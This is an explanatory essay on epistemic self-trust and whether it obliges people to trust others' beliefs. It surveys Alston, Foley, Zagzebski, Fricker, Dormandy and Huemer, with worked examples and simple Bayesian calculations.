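# Epistemic Self-Trust as a Ground for Trusting Other People's Judgment

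## What epistemic self-trust is and why it cannot be avoided

Epistemic self-trust is a person's reliance on their own faculties, and on the beliefs those faculties produce, without independent proof that the faculties are reliable. The faculties are perception, memory, introspection (awareness of one's own thoughts and feelings) and reasoning. Philosophers have known since antiquity that such proof is hard to find, and for most of that time sceptics used this to argue that people know little or nothing. More recently, Richard Foley, Linda Zagzebski and others have argued that because everyone trusts themselves without proof, they must, to be consistent, also give some trust to other people. Whether this argument succeeds depends partly on what self-trust is and on what, if anything, makes it permissible.

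### Why every check runs in a circle

A woman remembers that the front door of her childhood home was green. Her brother says it was blue, so she finds a photograph, and the door in it is green. This is a sensible way to check her memory, but it relies on her sight to see the photograph, on her memory that the house in it was hers, and on her reasoning from the colour of the print to the colour of the door. To check her sight, she can look again in better light or ask a friend, whose answer she then has to hear and understand. She can test any one of her faculties with the help of the others, but she cannot test them all at once, because she would have none left to test them with.

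Zagzebski (2013), in *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth*, bases her case on the claim that nobody can step outside their faculties to check all of them. She also suspects that nobody can certify even a single basic faculty without using it, but her case doesn't need this stronger claim. She thinks the circular checks are still worth having. Many beliefs fail them, as when a memory clashes with a photograph, and people whose perceptions and memories clashed all the time would be much worse off. But the fact that most people's beliefs pass does not prove that their faculties are reliable.

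William Alston gave the difficulty its present name. In *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston 1986), he asks how he could find out whether someone is right to believe that there is a goldfinch outside a kitchen window. He could look. He could set up a camera, but then somebody has to look at the pictures, and if a second instrument reads the pictures, somebody has to read that instrument. He also imagines a science of ecology so exact that one could infer the bird's presence without seeing it, as astronomers inferred Neptune. But people would have built that science out of observations, and would need more observations to apply it to this window on this morning. Appeals to practical success also depend on the senses. Relying on the senses lets people predict and control events, and independent observers mostly agree, but we know this because we looked to see how the predictions turned out and listened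 to what the observers told us.

Alston calls a faculty reliable if it tends to produce mostly true beliefs in the kinds of situation in which people normally use it. A reliable faculty may still fail in fog, or in a world run by a deceiving demon. The appropriate trust in such a faculty is therefore prima facie, meaning that it is given by default and stands until there is a reason against it. A defeater is information that removes or weakens the reason for a belief or for trusting its source. If the woman learns that somebody tinted the photograph by hand, she has a defeater for her belief about the door, but she can still trust her eyes. If an optician tells her that she confuses green with blue, she has a defeater for trusting her colour vision.

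Alston left room for a proof that used no observation, and Descartes had tried to give one. Descartes held that whatever he perceived clearly and distinctly (roughly, whatever is evident to careful thought alone) is true, because a good God would not allow otherwise. But he argued for God's existence and goodness using steps he accepted because he perceived them clearly and distinctly. This is called the Cartesian circle. Foley's *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001) argues that the problem would remain even if nobody could doubt that God exists, because human minds might be unable to doubt some falsehoods. Foley makes the same objection to more recent philosophers, such as Hilary Putnam and Donald Davidson, who argue from the nature of reference or belief that nearly all of people's beliefs could not be false at once. Their arguments are intricate, and a reader can assess them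 only with the faculties in dispute.

Some philosophers answer that sceptics cannot complain, since they too use their faculties in raising the doubt and so presuppose what they question. Foley thinks this reply fails. A sceptic can assume for the sake of argument that human faculties are reliable and then try to show that using them rigorously enough produces evidence that they are unreliable. The attempt may not succeed, but it is not incoherent.

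### What the circle spoils

An argument is logically circular when its conclusion appears among its premises, and such an argument establishes nothing. Epistemic circularity, the fault of defending a faculty's reliability by an argument that uses that same faculty, is subtler. Alston illustrates it with a track record:

1. At one time, a person formed the perceptual belief that there was a tree ahead, and there was a tree ahead.
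2. At another time, a person formed some other perceptual belief, and it too was true.
3. And so on through a large, well-chosen sample, in which, say, 97 per cent of the beliefs are true.
4. Therefore sense perception is reliable.

The premises don't state the conclusion that perception is reliable. But we find out that there was a tree by looking, so anyone who accepts the premises is already treating perception as reliable in practice. Alston attributes this to the human situation, since a creature that could learn about trees in some other way could use the same argument without circularity.

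Alston then concludes that such an argument can still justify belief in its conclusion, which many of his readers have resisted. Suppose that a perceptual belief is justified if it arises from sense experience in the usual way and the person has no overriding reason against it. Then someone can be justified in accepting the premises before they have any justified belief about perception in general. They take its reliability for granted without yet having a case for it, and they can get one from the argument. Opponents add that the person must also be justified in believing that perception is reliable. Alston answers with a regress. If experience is not enough without a justified belief that experience is reliable, it is hard to see why experience together with that belief should be enough without a further belief that the combination is reliable, and so on forever. At some point, meeting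 a condition has to be enough without a further justified belief about that condition, and he sees no reason to put that point off.

The regress is a good argument against the extra condition, but the result is still uncomfortable, as shown by a case of Jonathan Vogel's that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts. Roxanne believes her car's petrol gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. She looks at it, comes to believe that it reads full and that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, though she has never checked the tank. If the gauge is in fact reliable, then any theory on which a reliable source can give knowledge to people who don't know it is reliable seems to allow that Roxanne now knows her gauge is reliable. Almost nobody thinks she does. Alston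 later remarked that a believer in crystal balls could argue in the same way.

But forbidding the procedure outright also causes a problem. If people had to know that a source was reliable before they could learn anything from it, they would first need to know that some of its results were true, and for that they would need a source already known to be reliable. Nobody could then know anything, a difficulty that ancient sceptics called the problem of the criterion. According to the encyclopedia, there is no fully satisfactory way to avoid both problems, which seems a fair assessment of the debate.

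A circular argument for a faculty's reliability is no help for at least three purposes. It will not persuade anyone who sincerely doubts the faculty, because that person will doubt the premises too. It cannot remove a defeater, so a woman with reason to distrust her colour vision does not regain trust in it by looking at more colours. Nor can it give what Alston calls full reflective justification, in which a person supports every premise with a further argument. Anyone who tries this soon has to cite the reliability of perception as an explicit premise, which makes the argument logically circular. So some unproved self-trust remains, however carefully a person inquires.

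### Bare reliance, belief, confidence and care

Writers use the word "self-trust" for several different attitudes, and a person can have some of them without the others. The thinnest is bare reliance. Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, defines relying on a fact as accepting it, if only as a background assumption, and acting in a way that is likely to turn out well only if the fact obtains. A driver who passes the last petrol station without stopping relies on having enough petrol in the tank. Similarly, people rely on their faculties whenever they form beliefs with them, even if, like small children, they have no opinion about the faculties themselves. A philosopher convinced by the sceptics may suspend judgement about perception, or even think it unreliable, while still relying on it to avoid buses. Fricker regards this situation as unfortunate but perfectly possible.

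Believing that one's faculties are reliable therefore goes further than relying on them. The difference matters because a belief can be true or false and can serve as a premise for other conclusions. Mere reliance is something a person does, and it is much less clear what follows from it.

Zagzebski also requires an attitude. In 2012 she described trust as reliance combined with a feeling of confidence and an absence of doubt and insecurity. In her 2013 paper, people with self-trust assume that their faculties are generally reliable, rely on them, and are as confident as they would be with a non-circular proof of that reliability, which nobody has. She separates assuming from relying because someone can think a source reliable and never use it, as when a person judges two newspapers equally accurate but reads only one. Fricker accepts that these feelings can accompany self-trust but does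 not treat them as part of it. She focuses on people's reliance on their faculties without adequate evidence that the faculties are reliable, which she calls epistemic faith. The two accounts disagree about someone who second-guesses every memory but still uses their memory because they have no alternative. This person trusts themselves by Fricker's definition, but lacks the confidence that Zagzebski's requires.

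The philosopher Katherine Dormandy thinks that all of this still falls short of trust. On her account of trust between people, a traveller who trusts a colleague to collect her from the station counts on him to come because he cares about her or her need. She also expects it of him, and may feel betrayed if he fails through his own fault. Nobody can feel that way about a shelf, and Dormandy thinks the same is true of short-term memory. Foley, Fricker and Zagzebski all describe self-trust as directed at a person's faculties, and Zagzebski compares it with trusting a car, so on Dormandy's view they are describing reliance.

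Dormandy argues from three premises that people can and should do more than this. The first is that people rely on themselves as well as on their faculties, since the person decides where to direct attention, which questions to ask and whether a matter needs more thought. She argues that Foley and Zagzebski partly admit this when they answer the charge of dogmatism by asking people to reflect responsibly, because a faculty cannot be responsible. The second is that reliance on oneself can have the marks of trust. Someone facing a big decision may count on themselves to research it properly because they care about getting it right, and may reproach themselves for a sloppy mistake. The marks can also be absent, as with a child who does the least homework he can get away with. He relies on himself to learn but does not care whether he does. The third is that trusting oneself works better than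 merely relying on oneself, because care and commitment motivate a person, and people tend to do better when they are trusted and worse when trust is conspicuously absent. Dormandy counts recognition as well as knowledge among the benefits, as when a committee member trusts herself to speak instead of letting others talk over her.

Defenders of the faculties-only view can accept much of this, but reply that a person who manages their faculties well has only those faculties to do it with, since deciding that a question needs more thought is itself reasoning. Dormandy's idle child does show that having a capacity differs from using it well, so the person still matters. But care and commitment do not remove the circularity. A conscientious person deceived by a demon would care just as much and be wrong about nearly everything. Dormandy herself says that people need to rely on their faculties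 to form beliefs, and that this reliance must be rational if any of the beliefs are.

Dormandy's claim about results is also less secure than the rest. The psychology behind it concerns the effect of one person's trust on another, and she extends it to a single mind by analogy. The extension is plausible for a nervous speaker but less obviously right for someone adding up a column of figures, who might do better with a little distrust. People can also lack self-trust in her sense, as the idle child shows, so nobody can defend it as unavoidable. She gives a good account of something that a person can lose through depression or low self-esteem, but the problem of missing proof concerns the more basic reliance beneath it.

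### What makes it permissible

Foley puts most of the weight on reflection: a person's beliefs are rational if they would survive the person's own careful criticism. But the reflecting is done with the very faculties in question, so he needs some reason why people may use them before they have reflected at all. Fricker finds an argument for this implicit in his discussion and spells it out roughly as follows:

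1. If a person ought not to do something, they are able to refrain from it.
2. Nobody who is to have any beliefs at all is able to refrain from using their faculties.
3. So it is false that people ought not to use their faculties.
4. Whatever is not forbidden is permitted, so people may use them.

She acknowledges that this permission is weak. It clears people of wrongdoing but provides no positive support for their faculties. She compares them to someone fleeing a predator who reaches a ravine with one rickety bridge. Crossing is the best thing to do, even without evidence that the bridge will hold, but the need to cross does not make the bridge any safer.

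The second step is conditional, since a person might in principle try to have no beliefs, and ancient sceptics did recommend suspending judgement. Fricker replies that this is not realistic in everyday life, which is hard to dispute. The step also applies only to the faculties taken together. People do stop relying on their sense of direction or their memory for names, and once they have evidence against one of these, they cannot claim they have no choice but to trust it.

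Zagzebski starts with what people want. Practically everyone wants to find out how the world is and believes that they can. Sceptics share the desire, or their scepticism would have no point. Nobody has non-circular support for the belief, so a person can keep it only by trusting the faculties that they think lead to truth. People cannot give the belief up, so they must trust their faculties. Someone who wanted the truth and thought they could reach it, but did not trust their only means of reaching it, would be in conflict with themselves, and avoiding that conflict matters more than avoiding blame.

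However, one unproved attitude is still supporting another, and the argument depends on the words "cannot give up", as Fricker's does. Their importance becomes clear later in the same paper, where Zagzebski extends the reasoning to a natural desire for connectedness with the universe. She holds that whoever trusts the desire for truth has prima facie reason to trust this desire too. Readers who doubt this will ask what sets the desire for truth apart, and the most obvious answer is that nobody can do without it. In a 2012 passage that Fricker quotes, Zagzebski argues more boldly that either self-trust is among the things that count as reasons or there are no reasons. A determined sceptic will accept the second alternative, but the argument is strong for everyone else, because anyone who thinks they have a reason for anything has already relied on the faculties they used to weigh it.

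Crispin Wright's proposal is more ambitious because it offers people a warrant for accepting that their senses are reliable. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, Wright adopts Wittgenstein's idea that some propositions must stay fixed for inquiry to proceed, like the hinges of a door. Wright treats these hinges as genuine propositions, though Wittgenstein may have regarded them as neither true nor false. Wright holds that people have an entitlement to them, which is an unearned justification that requires no evidence. People have this entitlement before they form any perceptual beliefs, so it breaks the sceptic's circle.

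Wright bases the entitlement on the argument that people who refused to take such things for granted would end in "cognitive paralysis". Duncan Pritchard objects that this is an excellent reason to find the assumption useful, which sceptics never denied, but does not bear on whether it is true. By 1993 Alston had defended reliance on the senses on openly practical grounds, arguing that people could abandon such deeply rooted habits only with extreme difficulty and had no better-supported ones to adopt. He had given up that defence by 2005.

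Being unable to avoid self-trust is not a reason for it, at least if a reason for believing something has to bear on whether it is true. Fricker holds this standard and applies it to her own argument. She treats the fact that people cannot help trusting themselves as part of a philosopher's explanation of why they are not at fault, not as evidence that they themselves have. Similarly, someone with a compulsion may be unable to stop believing that the stove is on when it is off, and we do not blame them. Ordinary self-trust differs from the compulsion because the sufferer or a friend can check the stove, but nobody can step outside all their faculties to check whether they work. People are therefore permitted to start by trusting themselves, but their internal checks are imperfect and defeaters can still undermine that trust. How far this permission extends to trusting others remains open,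 because people can decline to rely on any particular other person's opinion but not on their own minds.

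## Egotism, egoism and universalism about other people's beliefs

A woman learns that a stranger on the platform believes the last train has gone. She may take this as a reason to believe it herself, or she may give it no weight until she knows something about the stranger. Foley distinguishes three policies she could follow. An epistemic egotist never takes another person's belief as a reason to believe the same thing. An epistemic egoist does so only after finding evidence that the person is reliable on the matter. An epistemic universalist takes anyone's belief as some reason to believe the same thing, unless there is a defeater, such as strong evidence for the opposite or signs that the person judges such matters badly.

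Egotism, egoism and universalism are policies about other people's beliefs, which are different from their statements. People sometimes lie, so a hearer often has to ask whether a speaker is sincere. Foley (2001), in *Self-Trust and the Authority of Others*, sets that problem aside by supposing that the hearer can tell what the speaker really believes, and asks how much this should affect the hearer's own opinion. Fricker points out that beliefs and statements would differ in reliability even if nobody lied. People seldom mention the dull things they believe, and the surprising things they do mention are more likely to be false. On the other hand, speakers take responsibility for what they assert, and may be more careful about it than about their private beliefs.

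### How one person's belief can affect another's

In a 2005 paper, Foley describes three ways in which other people can affect what someone believes. Suppose a neighbour thinks that a beam in a woman's roof is rotten. He can use rational persuasion by taking her up to the loft, pushing a screwdriver into the wood and explaining what that means. If he succeeds, she has reasons of her own and no longer needs to trust his opinion. If she can't get into the loft, she may believe him because he is a surveyor who has inspected roofs for thirty years. She is then relying on his specialised authority, the credibility people give someone because of evidence of their training, position or track record. In universal trust, she takes his belief as a reason to think the beam is rotten even though she knows nothing else about him.

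The egotist allows only rational persuasion, the egoist allows specialised authority as well, and the universalist allows all three. Egotism is stricter than it looks, because a persuader usually asks the listener to take some facts on trust. If the neighbour mentions that this kind of timber fails quickly in damp lofts, an egotist has to check that herself before relying on the claim.

Writers use the word "egoism" for different views. Foley's 2001 book gives the egotist and the egoist separate names, but his 2005 paper uses "egoism" for the view that only rational persuasion may change a person's mind, which the book calls egotism. Zagzebski counts both of Foley's types as egoists. Anderson (2014) explains in *Epistemic Authority and Conscientious Belief* that Zagzebski's extreme egoist trusts nobody but herself, while a less extreme one trusts others when her own faculties give her reason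 to. In *Ethical and epistemic egoism and the ideal of autonomy*, Zagzebski (2007) had earlier distinguished three degrees of egoism and argued that all of them are incoherent. Masakayan (2021), in *Vicious and virtuous epistemic egoism*, uses the word for the view that there are no prima facie reasons to accept testimony, meaning what others tell us, and defends a "weak" version. A writer who calls egoism incoherent may therefore mean refusing to believe other people at all, which is very hard to defend, or merely asking for evidence first, which has good arguments behind it.

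### The beliefs of Anonymous

Foley compares the positions using a person he calls Anonymous. A reader has a list of Anonymous's beliefs and knows nothing else about this person. The list gives what Anonymous believes, so sincerity is not an issue. The reader also has no evidence about Anonymous's training or track record, and so cannot treat Anonymous as a specialised authority. Only universal trust could give the reader a reason to believe an entry on the list.

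Suppose one entry is that a certain lake freezes over in most winters, and the reader has never heard of the lake. An egotist gives the entry no weight. It may make her curious, but she can't settle the question with a guidebook, since that would mean taking its author's word. She would have to visit the lake over several winters. An egoist also gives the entry no weight for now, but will accept it if she discovers that Anonymous has fished there for forty years. A universalist already has some reason to think the lake freezes, and keeps that reason unless she learns, say, that the lake is in the tropics.

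The example seems to favour the universalist, because most people would feel at least a slight pull towards believing the entry. However, an egoist can explain this pull. The reader knows that Anonymous is a person, and most readers have found other people mostly right about lakes and weather. Huemer (2011), in *Epistemological Egoism and Agent-Centered Norms*, argues that this sort of experience is what justifies trust in others. When another person seems to see a squirrel, there almost always is one, and anyone who has noticed this can rely on the next report of a squirrel.

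This shows that the definition of egoism is ambiguous. If the egoist needs evidence about Anonymous in particular, she has to ignore even Anonymous's belief that there are other people. If evidence about people in general is enough, she can accept many of the beliefs on the list. Fricker takes the more generous view. She thinks experience shows that normal adults are reliable about the obvious features of their surroundings and about platitudes, such as that they have bodies. She denies that it shows they are reliable about what happened at an important meeting, or which laptop is the best value on a small budget. Answering such questions correctly takes care, good judgement and knowledge of the subject as well as ordinary human faculties.

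The universalist and this kind of egoist agree about the dull entries, though for different reasons, but disagree about the interesting ones. Fricker thinks only the interesting ones matter, since nobody needs a stranger's help to know that there are other people. Anderson similarly worries that Zagzebski's defence of trust in others may cover only such things as telling the time or seeing that it is raining. Foley could reply that the division between dull and interesting entries is not so sharp. An opinion about the lake is not a platitude, but a stranger who holds one has probably seen the lake or heard from someone who has.

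### How much a stranger's belief is worth

The definition of universalism does not specify how much weight to give another person's belief, so Foley treats universalism as a matter of degree. People who give a stranger's opinion any credibility are universalists, whether they give it a great deal or hardly any.

A calculation shows how wide the range is. Suppose the reader initially thinks it 10 per cent likely that the lake freezes in most winters, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that a person like Anonymous is four times as likely to believe this if it is true as if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, she should multiply the odds by four, which gives 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent. She should still think that the lake probably does not freeze in most winters. If people like Anonymous were a hundred times as likely to believe it when it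 was true as when it was false, the odds would become 100 to 9, or about 92 per cent, and she could reasonably believe it.

In these terms, the egotist uses a multiplier of one for everybody on every subject, so other people's beliefs never change the odds. The egoist uses one until she has evidence for a higher number, and the universalist starts above one. The theorem takes the multiplier as an input, so it can't settle which of them is right.

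The calculation also separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The weak claim is that another person's belief is some evidence for what they believe. The strong claim is that, if there are no defeaters, this evidence is enough for full belief, and that a person can gain knowledge this way. Fricker attributes the strong claim to Foley because it fits everything he writes, though she notes that some of his statements are also consistent with the weak one. His view that universalism comes in degrees fits the weak claim better, since a person who gives a stranger's opinion very little credibility would rarely end up with full belief.

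Anderson finds a similar ambiguity in Zagzebski, who holds that another person's belief always gives one a prima facie reason to share it. Anderson explains that Zagzebski means a reason that has real weight but need not be decisive and that other evidence may easily defeat, though a quick reader could take the principle for the strong claim. Anderson considers the principle plausible because it is so weak. Zagzebski does add that trusting someone often gives a person a decisive reason.

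The force of much of Fricker's criticism depends on which claim Foley is making. She is right that being human does not make someone a reliable judge of laptops, and this is a serious objection to believing whatever the first stranger says about them. But a stranger could be a poor judge of laptops and still do a little better than chance, which is enough for the weak claim that the stranger's opinion gives us some reason to believe it. A reason that small, however, will seldom settle a question.

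### Why egotism is close to incoherent

Hardly anyone defends pure egotism. Fricker's objection to it relies on the fact that nobody can know something false. Suppose an egotist has not checked whether the family shop is locked, and her brother believes that it is.

1. The egotist grants that her brother knows that the shop is locked.
2. If he knows that it is locked, then it is locked.
3. So she should believe that it is locked, and her only ground for this is that her brother knows it.
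4. But an egotist never takes another person's belief as a reason, so she cannot grant that he knows.

The same reasoning applies to anything else another person might know, so Fricker concludes that the egotist cannot admit that anyone else knows anything. An egotist could perhaps admit that her brother knows things she has already found out for herself. But she would still have to deny, or at least never grant, that he knows anything else, even what he had for breakfast.

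Fricker calls egotism nearly incoherent, and the qualification is fair because a person can think without contradiction that she alone knows anything. But the egotist believes that her own eyes and memory give her knowledge, so she would have to explain why her brother's never give him any. An egoist avoids this problem because she can credit her brother with knowledge, and believe what he believes, once she has evidence that he is reliable.

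### The case for egoism

Discussions of the view that people should think for themselves usually start with John Locke. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* recounts, he held that "other men's opinions floating in one's brain" are not real knowledge. He also warned that if the opinions of people one thinks well of were good grounds for belief, people would have reason to be Protestants in England and Catholics in Spain. According to Foley's summary, given in First Things' *Lockean Individualism*, Locke wanted people to base their opinions on what they know with certainty, work out how probable each proposition is on that evidence, and be only as confident as the probability allows. Foley thinks Locke was too optimistic about how well individuals do when they use their own minds properly. Locke's warning is still a good one, because communities do pass on their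 errors, and a person who never asks why a neighbour is worth believing has no protection against them.

In the eighteenth century, David Hume thought people should accept testimony only as far as experience supports its reliability, which makes him a forerunner of the egoist. Thomas Reid thought that nature disposes people to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, and that they may trust testimony by default. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, philosophers now call Hume's side reductionists and Reid's side anti-reductionists, because the two sides disagree about whether perception, memory and inference can supply all the support that testimony needs. A review of Foley's book in *Logical Analysis and History of Philosophy* (2005) explains that Foley rejects both views. He thinks Hume's followers demand evidence that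 nobody could collect, and he doubts Reid's followers can show that testimony must be credible. His own universalism rests on how people happen to be, especially how much they resemble one another.

Fricker gives egoism a workable rule. She says people should defer weakly, accepting another's view where they have no firm opinion, just when they have empirical grounds to think the other person is an expert on the topic. They should defer strongly, giving up a firm opinion of their own, when they have empirical grounds to think the other person is more expert than they are. So a walker who has no idea what bird is overhead should believe a competent birdwatcher. If she is already sure it is a buzzard, she should change her mind only for someone who knows birds better than she does. The rule allows a great deal of trust. Despite having no medical skill herself, Fricker relies on her doctor because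 the doctor went to an excellent medical school.

Huemer holds that people start by trusting themselves but that "others have to earn your trust". His reason is that people cannot check their own experiences without relying on them, but they can check on others using what they already believe.

An obvious objection to epistemic egoism is that it treats oneself as special without good reason. Huemer considers a reply modelled on the ethical egoist, who says that everyone should pursue their own interests and claims no special importance for his own. He acknowledges that the reply is weaker for beliefs, because truth is the same for everyone, while what is good may differ from person to person. If two people have many conflicting intuitions, at most one of them can be reliably right, so a person who always sided with her own intuitions would in effect be claiming to be the most reliable person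 in the world. Huemer answers that a sensible egoist soon finds that many others are at least as reliable as she is, and defers to them. In practice she behaves much like someone who gave equal weight to everyone's experiences from the start.

This is a good defence of egoism as an account of where reasons come from, but it is less clear that an egoist can gather enough evidence to trust other people as much as she ordinarily does. The reviewer of Foley's book describes a dilemma. If she uses only what she has seen for herself, she has checked far too few reports to say much about people in general. If she adds other people's reports of how testimony has turned out, she relies on testimony to justify relying on testimony. Fricker's patient, for example, presumably learned from other people that the medical school is excellent.

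An egoist can reply that trust grows in stages. She first checks her friends' reports of squirrels and rain, and then takes their word about other people. But her evidence gets weaker with each step away from what she can check, and friends who are right about the weather may be wrong about medical schools. She also learned much of what she uses to check other people's opinions from parents and teachers, when she was too young to check anything. Foley bases his argument for universalism partly on this fact.

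## The argument from shared influence and similar minds

Foley starts from the trust people can reasonably place in their own present opinions, and uses it to explain how far they should trust others and their own past and future selves. His case for universalism combines two arguments, one based on the influence of those who taught people and the other on the similarity of human minds. The arguments cover different people and have different weaknesses.

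### Two routes from self-trust to trust in others

The argument from shared influence concerns the people who shaped a person's beliefs:

1. A person trusts her own beliefs, and so takes them to be mostly accurate.
2. Most of them came from other people. Parents, siblings and teachers gave her the earliest ones, and she formed the rest against that background, often by listening to others again.
3. If the people who influenced her were unreliable, her own beliefs would be unreliable too.
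4. So, to be consistent, she must give those people's beliefs prima facie trust.

Fricker quotes Foley's description of people's belief systems as "saturated with the opinions of others". The third premise is still open to question, because people correct some of what they learn. Suppose a woman took 80% of her beliefs from others unchanged and worked out the other 20% herself. If 90% of all her beliefs are true, at least 87.5% of the borrowed ones must be true, even if she made no mistakes in the ones she worked out herself (0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 = 0.9). So she can't think well of her beliefs as a whole and badly of the ones she borrowed.

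But the seven-eighths applies only to the beliefs she borrowed and kept, and her teachers believed many other things. She may have kept what her father told her about baking and rejected what he told her about politics. Her self-trust then gives her a reason to trust him about baking. But she probably gave up his politics after listening to someone else, so the same argument gives her a reason to trust that person about politics.

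Most of the people alive have never influenced her, even indirectly. For them Foley needs the argument from similar minds:

1. A person trusts the beliefs that her faculties produce in her environment.
2. A stranger has broadly similar faculties and lives in a broadly similar environment. Foley thinks this holds across times and cultures.
3. If such faculties in such an environment make her beliefs mostly accurate, they will do the same for the stranger's beliefs.
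4. So, unless she has reason to think that the stranger is different, she must, to be consistent, give the stranger's beliefs prima facie trust.

In both arguments, the pressure to trust others comes from what the person reasonably believes about the influence or the similarity. Foley studies trust from the standpoint of someone who wants her views to withstand her own criticism, so a similarity she did not suspect would put no pressure on her.

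### Interpretation, contingency and defeaters

Foley also draws on Donald Davidson's account of interpretation, which concerns how we work out what other people mean and believe. Davidson held that, at least in the simplest cases, we have to take people's beliefs to be about whatever causes them. If a stranger says the same unfamiliar word whenever it starts to rain, an interpreter will take the word to mean rain. If she instead took it to mean sunshine and thought he was wrong every time, she would have no reason to think he was talking about the weather. An interpreter who found the stranger wrong about nearly everything should conclude that she had misunderstood him.

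Foley does not accept that this refutes the sceptic, but the argument from similar minds does not need it to. It requires only that the stranger's beliefs are mostly accurate if the interpreter's are, which follows if they largely share the same beliefs. However, Davidson's point is strongest for simple beliefs. Two people who agree about rain, bread and furniture can understand each other even if they disagree about politics.

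Foley admits that his conclusion is contingent, meaning it could have been false. A woman who had grown up without human company would have got none of her beliefs from other people, and one with good evidence that her mind worked unlike anyone else's could not infer other people's reliability from her own. The conclusion holds for actual people because of what they have learned about themselves and others.

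The trust is also only prima facie. A person can lose it by learning that the stranger has a bad record on the subject or lacks the information, training or ability to judge it. A conflict with her own opinion can also defeat it, which raises further problems. Foley adds that the pressure to trust is strongest for beliefs close to those all humans share. This nearly concedes the main objection to his argument.

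### Four bridging principles

To reason from her own reliability to someone else's, a person needs a general principle connecting the two, which Fricker calls a bridging principle. Fricker tests four that start from a person's belief that her own faculties are reliable. She treats a fifth, BP5, separately because it starts only from the fact that the person relies on her faculties.

BP1 is the principle that if my faculties are reliable, so are those of anyone sufficiently similar to me in the respects that matter for reliability. Fricker thinks this needs no evidence to be compelling, but finds it nearly empty because it leaves open who is similar and which respects matter. If the only respect that matters is having reliable faculties, BP1 amounts to the claim that people with reliable faculties have reliable faculties. The comparison with oneself then adds nothing, and we might as well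 look directly for evidence that the other person is reliable.

BP2 fills this gap by mentioning particular features. If I have features that explain why I am reliable, then anyone else who has them is very probably reliable too, and I may or should treat that person's beliefs as prima facie credible. Suppose a woman knows a lot of chemistry because her school taught it well. When she meets another former pupil, she can infer that this person probably knows some chemistry too. The features have to explain the reliability, so if she is also left-handed, she can't conclude that left-handed people know chemistry. Fricker notes that, strictly speaking, a lawlike correlation would be enough, but she doubts that anyone could firmly establish one without finding an explanation behind it.

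She thinks BP2 is sound, but people can use it only after finding out that they are reliable on the subject, that they have the feature, that the feature explains their reliability, and that the other person has it too. Nothing guarantees in advance that anyone will meet all these conditions. Someone might discover that she is alone in the world, or that everyone around her is unreliable, as far as she can tell.

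The remaining two principles would make this evidence unnecessary. According to BP3, if I am reliable, then so is any other normal member of my species. According to BP4, if I am reliable, then so is any other rational thinker and agent. Fricker finds it wholly implausible that anyone could know either of them a priori, that is, without evidence from experience. She says little to support this, but we can imagine without contradiction a village where one person reasons carefully and all the others, with equally good brains, believe whatever the loudest neighbour believes. She grants that any thinker must have some minimal ability to form true perceptual beliefs in some suitable environment, but a creature could have that ability and still be wrong about most things.

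Foley can agree with all of this, because he never claimed that the link was a priori. His argument has to work through BP2, with ordinary human faculties or a shared upbringing as the feature that explains a person's reliability. Its success therefore depends on whether these features explain that reliability.

### Dull beliefs, interesting beliefs and the old school tie

According to Fricker, shared faculties make people reliable about dull matters but not about interesting ones, and BP2 helps explain why. A woman is reliable about whether it is raining because she has eyes, and almost everyone else has eyes too. She is reliable about chemistry because she had lessons, so to infer the same reliability in a stranger, she would have to find that the stranger had lessons too. Being human explains her reliability only about things that nearly any human would get right. Fricker therefore accepts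 Foley's universalism only for dull beliefs.

She objects that the argument from shared influence is parochial. If a woman reasons that her upbringing made her reliable and that others had the same upbringing, she ends up trusting people who went to her school or belong to her profession, but the argument gives her no reason to trust a stranger from a different background. Locke's worry about Protestants in England and Catholics in Spain applies here too. Each group can use the argument to support trust in its own members, who will then confirm what the group already believes.

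Foley could reply that influence extends far beyond a school or a parish. A woman in Leeds, for example, learned arithmetic in a notation that came from India by way of Arabic scholars, and her chemistry teacher relied on experiments done in a dozen countries. This is a fair reply to the charge that the argument covers only a small group. But she got only arithmetic and chemistry from those people, so their influence on her is no reason to trust their modern compatriots about football or religion.

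To see how much the two arguments support, suppose Anonymous's list includes the claims that streets get wet when it rains, that a certain cough medicine works, and that a certain minister lied to parliament. The reader still knows nothing else about Anonymous.

The argument from similar minds fully applies to the claim that streets get wet when it rains. Anonymous has eyes and has almost certainly seen rain, and the reader is reliable on the matter for the same reasons. Shared influence adds little, since neither of them needed a teacher to learn this. But the reader already believes the claim, so the entry gives her a reason for something she did not doubt.

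Similar faculties give the reader some reason to trust Anonymous about the medicine. They make it likely that he is right about what he saw, for example that his daughter took the medicine and got better. But most coughs clear up without treatment, and a person with normal faculties can easily give the medicine the credit. If similar minds tend to make similar mistakes, the similarity is as good a reason to expect this mistake as to expect the truth. Shared influence would give the reader a stronger reason if Anonymous had learned about the medicine from the same doctors and textbooks as she did, because she already trusts what she learned from them. But the list does not show where he learned about it, and his source may have been an advertisement.

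The belief about the minister is the hardest to support. To be right for good reasons, Anonymous needs to know what the minister told parliament, that it was false, and that the minister knew this at the time. Ordinary faculties do not enable anyone to know these things, and most people who have a view about them got it from newspapers and friends. Shared influence can even favor the opposite view. If the reader grew up among the minister's supporters, the argument gives her a reason to trust people who think that the minister told the truth. It gives her no reason to trust Anonymous unless she finds out that he belongs to her circle, in which case his opinion may partly derive from hers.

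### Whether a weak presumption is enough

Foley's best reply is that he claimed only a weak presumption in favor of trusting others. That presumption survives even if Anonymous is a poor judge of cough medicine, as long as Anonymous does slightly better than chance.

The reply is worth something, but how much depends on the reader's situation. Suppose that people like Anonymous are one and a half times as likely to hold a belief of the relevant kind when it is true as when it is false. If the reader gave the medicine a 20 per cent chance of working, Anonymous's opinion that it works raises this to about 27 per cent, and she still should not take it. But if she is at a strange station and has no idea which of two platforms her train leaves from, an equally reliable stranger's opinion raises the chance that his platform is the right one from 50 to 60 per cent. She should go to that platform,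 since she has to choose one anyway. A weak presumption can therefore be a reasonable basis for action even when it falls well short of justifying full belief.

Even the weak version faces a difficulty. If Anonymous reads a newspaper that calls every minister of the other party a liar, he will think that this minister lied whether or not it is true, so his opinion is no evidence. Foley can answer that we do not know which newspaper Anonymous reads, and that among all the people he might be, those who think a minister lied are probably right a little more often than chance. That is plausible, but it is a generalisation about people, and the more generous kind of egoist, who accepts evidence about people in general, could reach it from experience without appealing to self-trust.

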